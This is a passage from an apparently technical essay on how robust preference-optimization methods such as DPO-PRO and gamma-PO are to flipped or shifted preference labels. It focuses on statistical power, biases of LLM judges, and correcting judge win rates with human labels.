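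The simulation uses the Eurus reward model to represent the population, which doesn't include GPT-4o-mini. But Kim and colleagues warn that reward scores are only a proxy for quality, especially on answers unlike those the reward model has seen.

DPO-PRO's gain at the largest radius probably arises because the model learns nothing from the preference data. DPO-PRO's worst case lowers support for the majority answer by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the label probability. If support falls below one half, the best margin is zero and the model learns no preference from the pair. At $\rho=0.1$ this happens whenever $q$ lies between 35% and 65%. A flip rate of 0.6 puts every label probability between 40% and 60%, so in theory the model stays at its reference policy, while DPO learns the reversed preferences. The average rewards fit this account. DPO-PRO averages 499.6 at $\rho=0.03$ and 499.4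 at $\rho=0.1$, as if both models had stayed at the same policy, while DPO averages 400.4. Adding the reference policy to the results table would show whether DPO-PRO did any better than no preference training.

Dr. DPO does best at 0.3 and worst at 0.6 with both graders. This is what one would expect from a method that exaggerates the majority, since the majority is right in the first case and wrong in the second. (The formula for Dr. DPO in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign and would emphasize the minority, but the results look like those of the original method.)

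### A test with a ground truth

Kim and colleagues also trained models for a maternal health program in India, where the nonprofit ARMMAN can make only a limited number of phone calls each week. The model reads a goal, such as giving priority to young mothers with low incomes, and writes a formula that decides whom to call. People had already written a correct formula for each goal, so the researchers could simulate the calls and measure how well each model's formula served it. GPT-4o-mini compared the same simulated outcomes. The table gives DPO-PRO's lead over DPO on both measures:

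| Radius | True reward, no flips | True reward, 0.3 | Judge win rate, no flips | Judge win rate, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 65 | 126 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.03 | 93 | 84 | −1.9 | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | 212 | 101 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 332 | 198 | 0.3 | 4.0 |

By true reward, DPO-PRO beats DPO at all four radii, with or without flips. Judge win rates don't show this lead in three of the eight cases, and they give the wrong direction for the robustness gain at two of the four radii. At $\rho=0.3$, the flips cut DPO-PRO's true lead by 40%, but its lead in judge win rate grew from 0.3 to 4.0 points. These errors may be due to too few comparisons. Nearly all the win rates match counts out of 585, which would give each gain a standard error of about 3 points.

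The workshop version of this experiment used a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and evaluated it only with the judge. At $\rho=0.1$, DPO-PRO trailed DPO by 19.7 points without flips and led by 18.9 at a flip rate of 0.3, a robustness gain of 38.6 points. With Phi-3-mini at the same radius, the gain was −1.8. Both versions used the same noise formula and judge, but the large gain did not recur when the base model, and perhaps other parts of the set-up, changed.

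### How many comparisons a small gain takes

Suppose a judge compares a robust model directly with DPO. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate that differs from 50% by $d$, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.25}{d^2}$$

comparisons. Detecting a win rate of 52% takes about 4,900. A robustness gain combines the errors of two such win rates, so a gain of 2 points takes about 9,800 comparisons in each condition. If the judge instead compares each model with a third one, as AlpacaEval 2 does, and the errors are independent, the number doubles again. Conversely, 805 direct comparisons in each condition can reliably detect only gains of 7 points or more.

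Other experiments with judges need far less data because they look for larger effects or rarer events. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether judges favor their own medical answers, calculates that 114 observations can distinguish a win rate of 65% from 50% with 90% power. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that 185 items are enough to detect a judge changing 10% of its verdicts when a simple rerun changes 5%. Rates close to zero vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%, where win rates between similar models fall.

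Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, look for effects much smaller than 15 points. Their method, γ-PO, gives each training pair its own target margin, larger for pairs the model already separates clearly and smaller for pairs that look ambiguous. They applied it to DPO and to SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token. A version of GPT-4 judged each model's answers, comparing them with its own answers on AlpacaEval 2 and with an older GPT-4's on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard.

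Without flips, γ-PO raised SimPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.1 points on both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 1.9 on Mistral-7B and 5.7 on Qwen2.5-7B. Each win rate has a reported standard error of about 1.4 or 1.5 points, so the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2 points if their errors are independent. The 4.4% average improvement in the abstract is the mean relative improvement over the best competing method across four models and three measures. The mean absolute improvement is 1.5 percentage points. Ten of the twelve differences are positive, which is better evidence than any single difference.

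Sun and colleagues conclude that γ-PO also handles flipped data better. They tested this on Mistral, where its lead over SimPO was as follows:

| Measure | No flips | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | Gain at 0.1 | Gain at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 2.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

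γ-PO usually stays ahead, but it was already ahead. With independent errors, each gain has a standard error of between 2 and 3 points, so none of the six is distinguishable from zero. They could all be real and these benchmarks would not show it.

Judge win rates can detect larger gains. RW-DPO's gain of 17.8 points in the flip test by Luo and colleagues was about eight times the standard error from sampling prompts.

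### What judge errors do to a win rate

Judges also make mistakes. Suppose people prefer the robust model's answer on a share $w$ of prompts, and the judge agrees with them with probability $a$ on every prompt. The judge's win rate is then $aw+(1-a)(1-w)$, and its distance from one half is

$$(2a-1)\left(w-\tfrac12\right).$$

This is the flip formula with the judge's error rate in place of the flip rate. At an accuracy of 0.8, a 5-point gap appears as 3 points. The number of comparisons depends on the square of the gap, so it grows by a factor of $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8:

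| Effect to detect | Perfect judge | Judge with 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of 55% | 790 | 2,200 |
| Win rate of 52% | 4,900 | 13,600 |
| Robustness gain of 5 points | 1,600 per condition | 4,400 per condition |
| Robustness gain of 2 points | 9,800 per condition | 27,300 per condition |

A judge can reverse one model's lead over another if its errors depend on which model wrote the answer. Errors that are equally likely on every prompt can only shrink the lead, as long as the judge is right more than half the time. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Fiedler shows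 that the same kind of bias applies when a judge chooses between two answers.

A judge can favor one of two models that people like equally. If it recognizes a better DPO answer 85% of the time but a better robust answer only 75% of the time, the robust model's win rate is 45% instead of 50%. This bias cancels out of the robustness gain if it is the same with and without the shift, leaving only the shrinkage. It doesn't cancel if the shift changes how the models write, for example if DPO produces shorter answers after training on flipped labels.

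Length is a likely source of such errors. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, lists it among the known biases of judges, along with confident wording, the order of the answers and a preference for the judge's own text. AlpacaEval 2 estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long, and this adjustment can matter more than the choice of method. In Sun and colleagues' results for Mistral, SimPO leads DPO by 10.6 points before the adjustment and 6.8 after it. For Gemma-2-9B, the adjustment turns a 1.3-point lead for DPO into a 3.1-point lead for SimPO. Sun and colleagues add that the version of the AlpacaEval software also affects the results.

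Adjusting win rates for length is appropriate if length distracts the judge from quality. But people often disagree about how long an answer should be. If the new population wants shorter answers and a robust model provides them, the adjustment removes part of the improvement that the test should measure.

### Whose preferences the judge applies

A more capable judge than GPT-4o-mini should make fewer mistakes, but on a contested pair it still has to take one side. Suppose that 20% of the pairs formed by the robust model's answer and DPO's are contested. The new population prefers the robust model's answer on 60% of those and on 49% of the rest. Its true win rate is

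$$0.2\times0.60+0.8\times0.49=51.2\%.$$

A judge that sides with the old population makes the opposite choice on every contested pair and reports

$$0.2\times0.40+0.8\times0.49=47.2\%.$$

More prompts only make this wrong answer more precise. With 4,900 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 45.8% to 48.6%, and the better model appears significantly worse. If the robust model gained more of the robustness the method was designed to provide and won 70% of the contested pairs, the true win rate would rise to 53.2%, but the reported one would fall to 45.2%.

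The judge's overall accuracy does not reveal this. This judge agrees with the new population on 80% of pairs, as does the judge with random errors above, which would have given a win rate of 50.7%.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues used Arena-Hard's judging instructions, which allow ties, to test how a judge handles pairs on which annotators disagree. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of these pairs and in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. So the fact that the judge picks a winner is little evidence that people would agree with its choice.

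The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of answers. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Among refusals, it preferred those that encouraged the user to seek professional help over those that plainly said the model couldn't comply. For ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while answers that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.9. If a new population wanted more refusals or more clarifying questions, a model that adapted to those preferences would lose under this judge.

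Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use judges. That makes sense for measuring general ability, but in a test of robustness to changing preferences it would remove the evidence of a gain. In the invented example, only the uncontested pairs would remain, and the robust model would win 49% of them.

The judge could also be given a persona, such as a description of the new population, and asked to choose as a member of that group would. If the persona leads it to the group's choice on a share $s$ of the contested pairs and changes nothing else, the robust model's measured win rate is $47.2+4s$ percent. The judge has to be right on more than 70% of the contested pairs for the robust model to appear ahead, and guessing on them gives 49.2%. The simulated survey respondents in the previous section are discouraging, since they often got even the direction of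 group differences wrong. But predicting a group's survey answers is a different task from comparing two texts, and a detailed description of a person may work better than a demographic label. Either kind of persona would need its accuracy checked on the contested pairs.

### Paired designs

In the invented example, 47.2% is a correct win rate for the old population. The robustness gain is therefore $51.2-47.2=4.0$ points, and the uncontested pairs contribute nothing to it, because both populations make the same choice on them. In general, if a share $c$ of pairs is contested and the new population prefers the robust model's answer on a share $u$ of those, the gain is

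$$c\,(2u-1).$$

If a shift changes only the test preferences, both populations can judge the same pairs. Detecting the 4-point gain with 80% power then takes about 970 prompts, compared with about 2,500 in each condition if the two populations judge separate prompts. When a scoring formula defines both populations, as in the emotion test, the formula can provide these verdicts for free, without a judge.

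Flipping training labels changes the models, so their answers differ between conditions, but the experimenter can still use the same prompts in both. If the two verdicts on a prompt then have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the number of prompts required. Pairing reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias of a judge that consistently favors answers that the wrong population prefers.

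### Correction with human labels

Reducing bias requires labels from people. Let $q_1$ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the robust model's answer when people prefer it, and $q_0$ the corresponding share for DPO's answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate both from a sample that people and the judge have both labeled, then correct the judge's win rate $\hat p$:

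$$\hat w=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

In the invented example, the new population's labels would give $q_1=0.77$ and $q_0=0.84$, and the formula would recover the true win rate of 51.2% from the judge's 47.2%. Using the overall accuracy of 0.8 for both would give 45.3%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. Labels from the old population would not help, because this judge always agrees with them. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have settled their disagreements beforehand, so the experimenter has to decide whose labels to use.

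A small sample of human labels can reveal a large bias, but confirming a small gain takes far more. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels give a 95% interval just under 10 points wide, even with unlimited judged prompts. Their variance formula implies that detecting a win rate of 52% would take about 8,700 human labels if the judge is right 80% of the time about two closely matched models. Having people make every comparison would take only 4,900. For models this close, using human labels to correct the judge's win rate saves labels only if the judge is more than 85% accurate.

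Prediction-powered inference, another correction, makes better use of the labels. It starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge only to reduce the error in that average, relying on it less when its verdicts correlate poorly with people's. In the same case, it needs about 3,100 human labels. Arawjo provides software for this method and advises that the squared correlation between judge and human scores should be at least 0.4 for a judge to be worthwhile. Below 0.2, the judge is too poor to use. For closely matched models, these thresholds correspond to accuracies of about 82% and 72%.

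The correction still matters when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is almost perfect.

The labels should also come from the models being compared. When Fiedler corrected both models in the biology test with error rates estimated from one shared set of labels, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and weakening the claim when those rates are high or differ between models.

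### Judges for each group

Calibrating the judge separately to each group would address the question of whose preferences count. Once each group has a corrected win rate, a weighted average gives the win rate for any mix of groups without further judging. But each added group requires more labels. With 200 labels per country in each of two conditions, a test on five countries would need 2,000, and each country's win rate would still have an interval roughly 10 points wide.

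*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without a judge by reweighting the questions in existing benchmarks until the total scores rank models as a target population would. In results from more than 4,000 models, the new weights often also worked for models not used in the fitting. But straightforward fitting takes about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, and the target preferences came from reward models that simulated them. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the method ordered between 62% and 78% of pairs correctly, depending on the target. That may help to choose among very different models, but the method is not accurate enough to distinguish a model trained with a robust method from one trained with DPO on the same base model.

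A cheaper option is to collect human labels only on pairs where the populations are likely to disagree. If the new population prefers the robust model's answer on 60% of these contested pairs, about 200 of its comparisons on them are enough to distinguish that preference from an even split. But contested pairs are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues built reward models to identify divisive pairs for removal, and the same models could select pairs for labeling, but they are not very accurate yet. Given one pair that divided annotators and one that didn't, the best versions scored the first as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing.
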